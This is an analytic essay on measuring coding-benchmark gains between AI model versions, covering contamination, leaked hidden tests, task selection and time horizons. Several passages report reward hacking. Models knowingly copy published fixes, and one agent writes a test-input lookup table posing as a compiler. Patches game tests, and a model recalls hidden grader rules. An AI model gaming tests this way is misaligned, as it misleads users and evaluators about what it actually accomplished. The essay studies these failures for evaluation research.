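Jain concludes that reward hacking is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models, with GPT models as a partial exception. Neither the trend nor the exception has held for later versions. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) had AI judges examine passing attempts on several benchmarks. They counted a violation only if the record showed that the model had knowingly used a shortcut relevant to its grade.

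On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

A fall like this can make a new version look worse than it is. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. On a leaderboard, those 12 tasks would count as a decline, although Fable 5 had not earned the passes. Open access to answers can therefore hide an improvement between versions as well as exaggerate one.

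The percentages are rough. Luo and colleagues used existing runs, in which the models did not all have the same access to the web and project history. To check the AI judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 attempts. They agreed on 31, and the judges gave the same labels on all of those. This agreement is reassuring about the clear cases, but the eight attempts on which the researchers disagreed are presumably the difficult ones.

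Training may explain why some versions copy so much. Reinforcement learning rewards a coding model when its work passes the tests, so if the training environment exposes the answer, the model gets rewarded for looking it up. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training another agent, reports an early run in which 42.84% of the rewarded attempts on one group of tasks had exploited an exposed solution. In one of the environments that *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes, 11 of 19 full rewards came from network downloads. Developers who close such leaks remove the incentive to copy, which could explain a sudden fall in copying between versions, but neither paper is about Anthropic's or OpenAI's training.

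The newest models solve nearly all of a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro without access to the published fixes during the test. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, removed the project history and cut off network access. On the remaining 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%, Fable 5.1 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. Some of the rise over Opus 4.8's 73.0% comes from the repairs, which made some previously unfair tasks passable.

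Even under the strict conditions, a model can pass without solving the problem, either by writing a wrong patch that the tests accept or by recalling a solution from training. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found such patches for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired benchmark. One was just a table of the 16 queries that the tests use. This does not show that the leading models relied on such patches. OpenAI documented recall in its February audit, and recall was the most common confirmed form of cheating in an audit of security tasks by Endor Labs, a software security company.

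### Whether looking up a fix should count

Programmers routinely look things up, so a model that finds a published fix has arguably done its job well. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing software documentation, acknowledges that internet access can be valuable in ordinary use, but its builders blocked it because 31% of runs in an earlier version retrieved the original change. Jain also accepts that some tests should allow internet access.

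If a team's bug is in an open-source library and the maintainers have already fixed it, finding that fix is the right thing to do, but a bug in the team's private code has no published fix. The standard score mixes these two situations in proportions that depend on how the benchmark was built. The strict score is the better guide to unsolved problems, though it may be a little low because the harness also blocks documentation and discussions that a programmer could legitimately use.

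How often a model copies also depends on its instructions. Jain notes that the model attempted reward hacking more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping. When Dan and colleagues tested Opus 5 with the network open, only 32 of 642 runs contacted code-hosting sites. The 63% figure therefore describes only Opus 4.8 under Cursor's instructions. Giving both versions the same instructions makes a comparison fairer, but the versions can still react differently to them.

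Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a coding product that competes with Anthropic's, it has its own model, and it recommends private benchmarks such as its own CursorBench. But its model, Composer 2.5, had the largest loss in the study, 20.7 points, and Cursor said it does not consider the model's standard SWE-Bench Pro score reliable. Scale AI's separate finding of a similar loss is better support than Cursor's candour, though Scale AI also has a stake in how people see its benchmark. Some newer benchmarks, such as *SWE-sweep* (2026), avoid the dispute by closing both routes from the start.

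### Changing the tasks

Blocking web access does not remove what a model learned in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two training practices. In "benchmaxxing", developers optimise towards a benchmark without training on its test items, for example by creating similar tasks or guessing what the grader rewards. "Benchleaking" is contamination with the test items themselves, including questions, answers or hidden tests. A model optimised towards a benchmark does well on the familiar tasks and worse on fresh variants, whereas a model trained on the test items may reproduce details that it could not have worked out.

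MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, alters 89 tasks from DeepSWE. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026) describes its tasks as original, with no published solutions to retrieve. The alterations change the starting code or a requirement, for example by demanding lowercase filenames. Lo and Lo updated the tests and reference solutions to match. A model can adapt by reading the altered task carefully, but if it has learned the usual answer, it may repeat that instead.

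*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment with two Chinese models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

These drops are hard to interpret because the altered tasks may be harder. An unusual requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong, even if it has never seen the original. Extra difficulty should lower both models' scores, so a larger drop for one would be better evidence that it had seen the originals. But Kimi's lead over DeepSeek shrinks only from 8.0 points to 5.5, a change well within the sampling error for 89 tasks.

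The experiment would be more informative about new versions if an old and a new version of the same model attempted both the original and the altered tasks. Suppose the new version scored ten points higher than the old one on the original tasks but no higher on the altered ones. The extra difficulty of the altered tasks would be unlikely to explain that difference alone, and most of the gain would probably come from familiarity with the benchmark.

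Another approach keeps the task and changes the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programs to write, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features without adding new requirements. All the frontier agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed when the features had to work together. Instead of a working compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line program that looked up the test inputs in a table.

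Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests in *SpecBench*, the opposite of the pattern Cursor reported. The two experiments measure different things. The *SpecBench* gap includes cases where a model, without cheating, fails to make the parts of a large program work together, and stronger models fail this way less often. Finding a published fix takes some resourcefulness, so stronger models may be better at it. A new model version could easily improve on one measure and get worse on the other.

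### Rules that appear only in the hidden tests

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is useful to compare with its predecessor because the two models have so much in common. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as July's Kimi K3 with further training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that it received substantially more reinforcement learning on the same base. Any difference in the two models' knowledge of a benchmark therefore probably comes from the additional training.

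In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported such a difference on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later edition of the command-line benchmark. According to the summary in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the new Kimi model in 23.3% of its attempts stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests, while Kimi K3 never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the new model still followed the old rule.

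*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated this test on 63 tasks, with one attempt per model on each task. An AI judge looked for cases where a model stated hidden rules that were neither in the task nor in anything the model had read during the attempt. It found such cases on 9 tasks (14.3%) for K3.1 Pro and 1 (1.6%) for K3. If the two models were equally likely to do this, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

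In a second probe, the researchers wrote the opening of each model's reasoning so that it would list the instructions it had received. K3.1 Pro then stated hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 did so on 6. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed the exact ranges that the hidden tests check for all four voices. Pushing a model to produce a list encourages guessing, which may explain K3's six cases but is much less likely to explain K3.1 Pro's four correct ranges.

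Another example comes from an ordinary problem-solving task about measuring beta activity in food. K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction to its calculation, for which it had a physical reason. It left the correction out on the basis of a supposed instruction against it, which the task did not contain. The value it submitted passed the hidden test.

These results are good evidence that K3.1 Pro had some exposure to the hidden tests, but they don't show how it happened. Feedback during training is one possible route. *Avalon-M1* describes an environment that responded to each failed submission with the names of all the hidden tests, but nothing links Moonshot to such a leak. The 14.3% is the share of tasks on which a rule appeared, not the number of points K3.1 Pro gained on the benchmark. The model might have passed some of those tasks without the rule, and it may have failed others despite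 it.

### Taking away credit for leaked items

When researchers can identify the leaked items, they can also adjust the score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an Anti-Hack score, which counts every leaked item as wrong and leaves the total number of items unchanged:

$$S_{\text{anti-hack}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,(1-\ell_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the model answered item $i$ correctly, and $\ell_i$ is 1 if the item leaked. To find leaks, the researchers gave a model one test question and let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question and its reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, solved one of the 164 short programming exercises in HumanEval and then wrote out the next four, including a spelling mistake from the original.

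The researchers applied the score to four base models, which have not yet had the later training that turns models into assistants or agents. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first place to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points.

The Anti-Hack score penalises leaked items rather than estimating ability. It removes credit for items the model might have solved anyway, just as Opus 4.8 could solve most of the problems whose fixes it copied. It also leaves credit for any item the model memorised but did not write out. ERNIE's score on HumanEval falls from 100% to 3.66% because 158 of the 164 exercises leaked. The model solved the other six, but six exercises are far too few to show how well it programs.

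## Newly written and private tests of hard engineering work

Even after an old benchmark is repaired, its fixes are still public, and its tests still come mostly from programmers who were checking one particular change. Several companies have therefore written new engineering tasks specifically to test models. They don't publish the solutions as real fixes, and they grade how the finished program behaves or whether a maintainer would accept the change. Most also withhold some or all of the tasks to keep the answers out of future training data.

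Withholding tasks doesn't by itself keep their solutions private. According to Scale Labs, SWE-Bench Pro has a held-out set of 858 tasks that, like the published ones, come from public projects. The fixes are still online, even though outsiders can't see which tasks are in the set.

### ExpertCrowd-SWE

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks from Toptal, a company that runs a network of freelance engineers. The tasks cover 87 open-source projects and 11 programming languages. Engineers wrote them for codebases they already knew, mostly using versions dated August or September 2026. They could base a task on an unresolved complaint, but not on a bug that someone had already fixed publicly.

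The median ticket is 148 words long, while the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The ticket states what the change should achieve, and the model has to work out how. Authors could make a task hard by requiring changes across several modules, including a real trade-off, or relying on conventions a careful reader could find in the code. They could not rely on facts missing from the project or on tests that accept only one unstated solution. That rule would have excluded the SWE-bench Verified task whose hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`.

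Before release, each task's grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the untouched code and a change that only added a comment. For 35 tasks, the grader also had to accept a different correct solution, and for 30 it had to reject a patch that cheats. These checks target the two errors the audits found in older benchmarks, but most tasks have no alternative solution to test whether the grader is too strict.

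The models work offline and can't read the project's later history, so both routes that Cursor closed in its rerun are closed here too. Vrdoljak and colleagues also compared the tasks with about 500,000 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates. They published 24 tasks and kept 76 private. Because the projects are public, the models have probably seen much of the surrounding code in training, but not the solutions.

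### Partial credit, blockers and gates

Each task has a list of weighted criteria, most of which are automated checks of what the program does. Authors can mark some criteria as blockers, which are things a maintainer would insist on. They can also add gates, which are conditions such as leaving the project's existing tests alone. The score for one run is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any gate fails} \\ \min\left(\sum_i w_i c_i,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if a blocker fails} \\ \sum_i w_i c_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

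Here $c_i$ is the score on criterion $i$, from 0 to 1, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The cap $\kappa$ is below full credit and can differ between tasks.

Suppose the task is to limit how often each user can call a web service. Enforcing the limit is worth 0.4, counting each user separately 0.3, and returning a clear error 0.2. The last 0.1 is for keeping existing settings working, which is a blocker with a cap of 0.60. A gate forbids edits to the existing tests.

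| What the model's change does | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meets every criterion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Returns an unclear error but is otherwise right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Breaks existing settings but is otherwise right | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Only enforces the limit, and breaks existing settings | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Meets every criterion but edits an existing test | 1.0 | 0 |

Pass/fail grading would reduce all but the top row to zero. That would hide most of the differences between weaker models, four of which earned full credit in only 1% to 4% of their runs. But with partial credit, a model's average can rise without the model finishing more tasks. If all of its runs improved from 0.4 to 0.7, it would gain 30 points without completing any task.

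### What the seven models scored

Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each of seven models five times on each task, all through one platform at high effort settings. None of the models ran in its company's own coding product.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
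| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs, so later versions have plenty of room to improve. Opus 5.5 fully solved more tasks in at least one run, while GPT-6 Astra fully solved more in all five. A team that can check several attempts and keep the best one might therefore prefer Opus 5.5, while a team that needs the first attempt to work might prefer Astra.

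Opus 5.5's lead of 3.6 points over Astra is not statistically significant (95% interval −1.4 to +9.7). The lead also depends on how the benchmark treats unfinished work. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated runs that hit the step or output limit, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and none by Astra. If 27 of Opus 5.5's 500 scored runs had received zero instead of its average score, its overall score would have been about 63.7%, the same as Astra's. This assumption is harsh because an unfinished run might still earn partial credit, but a customer would have paid for the discarded runs too.

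The hardest task is to extend a compiler called CirC so that it can export hardware descriptions. All seven models average between 2.3% and 2.7% on it. The task may be too hard for them, but a faulty grader could produce the same result, and audits of older benchmarks found faults in many of the tasks that looked hardest. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge check a sample of the grading.

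The seven models don't include two successive versions of the same model, so the results don't yet show how much a new version adds. If successive versions were tested, the last two columns of the table would help measure this. A new version that can solve harder tasks should solve more tasks at least once, while greater reliability should mainly increase the number it solves every time.

### Four other ways to write a hard test

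DeepSWE, which the data company Datacurve released in May 2026, has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects. One task, described in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, involves a small programming language called ABS. Programmers can already select part of a list in ABS by giving a start and an end, and the model has to let them also give a step, so that they can take every second or third item. According to VentureBeat, DeepSWE's reference solutions contain about 5.5 times as much code as SWE-Bench Pro's, while its instructions are less than half as long.

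According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's tests check observable behaviour, agents have no internet access, and every model now runs in the same simple harness. Datacurve had an AI judge review a sample of results, and it found that DeepSWE's tests rejected correct work 1.1% of the time and accepted wrong work 0.3% of the time. The rates for SWE-Bench Pro were 24% and 8.5%. Datacurve was comparing its own product with a rival's, but OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and also found serious faults.

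FrontierCode has stricter requirements for code quality. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects spent over 40 hours on each task. Each maintainer tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution and then to fail with a good one, to expose criteria that were too loose or too strict. The tests a model writes must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, so the change in the invented example that broke existing settings would score zero instead of 0.6.

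Some of FrontierCode's blockers concern style and design. In one task, the model must replace every printed warning in a program with calls to a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each multi-line warning and the old method for the rest. The program printed the right text, but the change failed because a future edit to the function could break it. A new model version that avoided this mistake would pass without solving a harder problem, so a gain on FrontierCode can come from cleaner code as well as from better problem-solving. Cleaner code still matters to users, since the AI evaluation group METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

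Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks in private code licensed from companies, while the other tests here use open-source code. In one task, a billing service has stopped charging tax. Some businesses that use the service set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and others collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt whichever business they buy from. The model has to handle all of these cases correctly and report each completed sale to the tax service. Each model attempted every task eight times, in a coding product such as Claude Code or Codex.

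The 34 tasks in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* are far larger, and each run can last up to 20 hours. In one task, the model rewrites the version-control program git in another programming language, and in another it trains a weather-forecasting model. Agents attempt each task five times, and the leaderboard gives their best, worst and average results. Comparing the best attempts of an old and a new version of a model would help to show what the new version can do that the old one couldn't, while their worst attempts would show how reliable each version is. On the benchmark's first version, agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task and failed nearly all of the tasks, according to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*.

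| Benchmark | Tasks | Grading | Runs per task | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 (76 private) | Partial credit, with blockers and gates | 5 | 67.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 (all public) | Pass or fail, on behaviour | 4 | 72.3% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private tasks by maintainers | Zero if a blocker fails, otherwise a weighted score | Several | 45.5% |
| Real-SWE | 10, in private company code | Pass or fail | 8 | 38.8% |
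| FrontierSWE v2 | 34, up to 20 hours each | 0 to 100% | 5 | Nearly all tasks failed on the first version |

These percentages measure different things, so they don't show which benchmark is hardest. For example, Opus 5.5 averages 67.3% on ExpertCrowd-SWE but earns full credit in only 26.6% of its runs.

### A gain that an easier test missed

The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 depends on the test. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.4 solved 56% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 70%. But in Jain's strict rerun of SWE-bench Multilingual, neither had a clear lead, and both scored about 73% to 75% at the high and xhigh effort settings.

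Chance is unlikely to explain all of the gain on DeepSWE. Even if the two models had attempted different sets of 113 tasks, once each, the 95% interval around the 14-point gain would run from about 1.5 to 26.5 points. They attempted the same tasks four times each, which should make the interval narrower.

The most likely explanation is that the tasks are harder. Both versions already solve about three-quarters of SWE-bench Multilingual, and some of the remaining tasks may have unfair tests, as some do on related benchmarks. DeepSWE requires much larger changes from shorter instructions, which gives the weaker model more ways to fail. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 missed stated requirements less often than any other configuration tested. That strength would make little difference on a small bug fix with one requirement.

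The comparison is not controlled, though. The models had only a command line on DeepSWE, while Cursor used its own harness. GPT-5.5 also cost more than GPT-5.4 on DeepSWE, with a median of $5.80 per attempt against $3.30, so part of its gain may come from the extra spending. Running both models on both benchmarks in the same harness, with equal spending limits, would show how much the tasks matter.

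GPT-5.5's results are less favourable on APEX-SWE, another newly written test, whose expert-written tasks require a model to connect software systems or diagnose faults in them. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) puts GPT-5.5 at 40.8% and the older GPT-5.3 Codex at 41.5%, with margins of error of more than six points either way. Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5% there, against 45.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, so the test can detect a large improvement. GPT-5.5's 14-point gain therefore seems to depend on the kind of work, and a buyer shouldn't expect it on every hard task.

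The DeepSWE result also doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 solved tasks that GPT-5.4 never could. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's leaderboard includes the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts. If that share rose about as much as the average score, GPT-5.5 can probably solve more tasks than GPT-5.4, but if it hardly changed, GPT-5.5 mostly solves the same tasks more reliably.

### Separating models that had bunched together

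Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a cleaner demonstration because it compares the same eight models on two versions of one benchmark. In the newer version, the reference solutions change 89% more lines on average and the tasks include 43% more blockers. Some of the added criteria test thoroughness. If a ticket describes a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the model should find and fix both.

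| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

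The range between the highest and lowest scores grew from 10.7 points on version 1.1 to 27.8 on version 2.0. GPT-6 Astra led Grok 4.7 by only 5.7 points on version 1.1, so a buyer could reasonably have concluded that Grok was nearly as good. On version 2.0, the difference is 14.2 points. The top two models are still only 2.7 points apart, which is too small a gap to interpret without error margins.

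SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. It is apparently the successor to SWE-1.7, a coding model that Cognition trained itself. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) explain in *SWE-1.7* that Cognition first developed its principles of good engineering through FrontierCode, then applied them in training. A model trained on those principles could do especially well on FrontierCode and lose some of that advantage when the tasks change. Cognition deserves some credit for publishing a table that shows its own model dropping so far.

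In Pan and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.8 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.7, by 8.0 points on FrontierCode 1.1 but by only 3.9 on each of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Multilingual. The gain was again larger on the harder test, FrontierCode, although some of it could come from tidier code.

### When every part has to work

A small improvement in a model can make a very large difference on long projects. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes how Replit, a platform where people build software by instructing an agent, tests models on 17 web products. The agent adds features one request after another, and an automated tester then works through the finished product like a user. The products have 544 test plans in total, an average of 32 each, and a build passes only if it passes all of its plans.

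Across three releases of one model family, the pass rate on the public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. Few results fit the definition of a hard-task gain as well as this one, because the earliest release almost never succeeded and the improvement did not require a larger budget.

The underlying change may still be modest. Suppose a product has 32 test plans that pass or fail independently. If each plan has a 90% chance of passing, the whole product works $0.90^{32}$, or about 3%, of the time. If each has a 98% chance, it works $0.98^{32}$, or about 52%, of the time. Real faults tend to occur together, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how better reliability on small parts can let a model complete projects it previously couldn't. For someone who wants a working product, the difference between solving harder problems and being more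 reliable on small parts then matters less than it does for someone with a single difficult bug.

Catasta found that even the top three models, which pass up to 98% of test plans, produce builds that work completely at most 65% of the time. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) tested longer chains of work. Each task has 5 to 15 steps, and each step is a request worth several hours of work that builds on the code the agent has already written. The best of nine models solved 18.5% of the tasks, and 38 of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. Those 38 are a good place to look for the next improvement on hard tasks, provided that their tests are sound.

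### How quickly the tests saturate

New tests can stop distinguishing between the leading models within months. When DeepSWE came out in May, GPT-5.5 led its nearest rival from another company by 16 points. In early October, according to Vrdoljak and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were within 0.9 points of each other on version 1.1, with scores between 71.4% and 72.3%.

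These models still fail more than a quarter of their attempts on DeepSWE, so a benchmark can saturate before scores are perfect. The models may all solve the same easier tasks and fail the same hard or faulty ones. A benchmark with low scores can also fail to separate the top models. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place at 34.7% on Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark by Snorkel AI (2026).

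The four models that scored close together on DeepSWE span 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks third among the seven models on DeepSWE but sixth on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The two benchmarks use different tasks, scoring and harnesses, any of which could contribute to these differences. Familiarity with the tasks could also contribute, because Datacurve published all of DeepSWE's tasks and the records of models' attempts. DeepSeek's drop on the altered versions of those tasks is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Once a task is published, models released months later may have trained on it.

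### Tasks chosen because models failed them

Vrdoljak and colleagues chose their final 100 tasks to be difficult for current frontier models. This keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but it means a 67% score doesn't show how well the model would do on a typical engineering ticket. Choosing tasks this way can also favour one model over another.

Imagine 200 candidate tasks and two equally good models, X and Y. Both models always solve 100 of the tasks, and neither ever solves 20. Only X solves another 40, and only Y solves the last 40. Each model therefore solves 70% of the candidates. If the builders keep only the 60 tasks that X failed, X scores zero and Y scores 67%.

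Rerunning both models would not help, because X fails those tasks every time. The same bias can affect a comparison between two versions of one model. If X is the old version and Y the new one, Y seems far better because the selection has removed every task on which Y does worse than X. Builders can avoid this by choosing tasks without looking at either version's results, or by choosing them with models that are not in the comparison.

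ExpertCrowd-SWE tried out each task on Claude Opus 5 during development. This doesn't seem to have put all of Anthropic's models at a disadvantage, since Opus 5.5 has the highest score. But Claude Fable 5.1 might share more of Opus 5's weaknesses than Opus 5.5 does, which could partly explain why it scores 17 points below GPT-6 Astra.

### Small samples and conflicting rankings

On Real-SWE, Fable 5.1 comes first with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 33.8%. This disagrees with ExpertCrowd-SWE, but only weakly, because Fable's lead amounts to four extra successes in 80 runs. Those runs cover only ten tasks, so one badly written task could move a score by ten points. The setting may also matter, since Fable worked on business software in Claude Code for Real-SWE, but on open-source projects in an outside harness for ExpertCrowd-SWE.

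Specific Labs also tested two generations of OpenAI's models in Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 16.2% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 33.8%. Since the code is private, published fixes can't explain the improvement. The result is encouraging, but ten tasks are too few to establish the size of this 17.5-point gain. If the two sets of results were independent, its standard error could range from about 7 points (if all ten tasks were equally hard) to 19 (if each model always solved some tasks and never solved the others).

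Running the same tasks more times would not fix this. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, repeated runs would move a model's score by at most about two points either way, while choosing a different set of 100 tasks could move it by 3.3 to 5.5 points. Even on this benchmark, average scores hide large differences between tasks. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. A team whose work resembles either group of tasks could get very different results from what the leaderboard suggests.

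### Who writes the tests, and who can check them

Good tasks take a lot of expert time to create, so most of these benchmarks come from companies with something to sell. Toptal, Datacurve, Mercor and Snorkel AI sell expert work or data, and a benchmark that current models fail is good advertising for both. Cognition sells Devin, a coding agent that runs on models from the companies Cognition ranks. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra quoted Cognition's head of research praising the model. These interests are a reason to give more weight to a gain that appears on benchmarks from several unrelated companies, though they don't show that the scores are wrong.

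Private tasks make independent checking harder. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks were public, but outsiders can't do the same for FrontierCode. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaned-up set of tasks. Maintainers of a private benchmark could meet much of this standard by letting an outside auditor see the tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

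ExpertCrowd-SWE partly addresses this by making 24 tasks public, so anyone can inspect their graders, but a fault in the other 76 would stay hidden from outsiders. An organisation that writes a private test from its own work avoids this problem because it can read every task and every failure. Epoch AI built such a test from its staff's real tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

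## Task length and combined indexes as scales of difficulty

Two methods are meant to put difficulty on a scale that holds across tests, because a benchmark score doesn't show how hard a task a model can handle. The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the scores of many models to estimate how hard each benchmark is.

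### How the time horizon works

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed task length as a scale of difficulty. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. When a model succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person.

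To obtain human times, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks and asks them to finish as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the data for 228 tasks, each of which typically had about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. For example, times of one hour and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. METR uses an expert's figure for the 29% of tasks where it could not get usable timings, often because too few people succeeded.

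Each model then attempts every task six times, within limits on tokens and time, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR chooses a harness to suit each model, so two versions don't always run in the same harness.

The last step is to fit a curve. If $p(t)$ is a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, METR's original method assumes that

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

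The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 at a 50% chance and about 1.39 at 80%. A larger $\alpha$ raises the whole curve, and $\beta$ is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Solving for $t$ gives the two horizons that METR reports:

$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta} \qquad\qquad t_{80} = 2^{(\alpha-1.39)/\beta}$$

### When the 50% horizon doubles and the 80% horizon barely moves

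Suppose an old version has $\alpha = 4.14$ and $\beta = 0.60$, which gives it a 50% horizon of two hours. Here are two invented successors, each with a 50% horizon of four hours:

| | Old version | New version, same slope | New version, flatter slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | 4.14 and 0.60 | 4.74 and 0.60 | 3.40 and 0.43 |
| 50% horizon | 2 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% horizon | 24 minutes | 48 minutes | 26 minutes |
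| Chance on a 5-minute task | 94% | 97% | 92% |
| Chance on a 30-minute task | 77% | 86% | 78% |
| Chance on a 2-hour task | 50% | 65% | 61% |
| Chance on an 8-hour task | 23% | 35% | 39% |

A developer could announce a doubled time horizon for either successor. The successor with the same slope improves on tasks of every length. The one with the flatter slope does better still on eight-hour tasks, but it hardly improves on the original model at half-hour tasks and is slightly worse at five-minute ones. This is close to a gain on hard tasks without a gain in reliability, and a team that mostly gives the model half-hour tickets would barely notice it.

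GPT-5, released in August 2025, showed a milder form of this pattern. According to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, its 50% horizon was about half again as long as that of OpenAI's earlier model o3 (2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 32 minutes), while its 80% horizon was a quarter longer (25 minutes, up from 20).

Such a difference in slope may be mostly noise. When Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, a method that gives all models the same slope beat METR's method, which fits a separate slope to each model, on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so no model could have a flatter slope than its predecessor, as the successor in the table does. Before concluding that a new version has improved only on long tasks, an evaluator should check its raw success rate on the short ones.

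Among tasks at a model's 50% horizon, there are also some it completes every time and others it fails every time, so it doesn't have an even chance on each. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if task length alone determined the chance of success.

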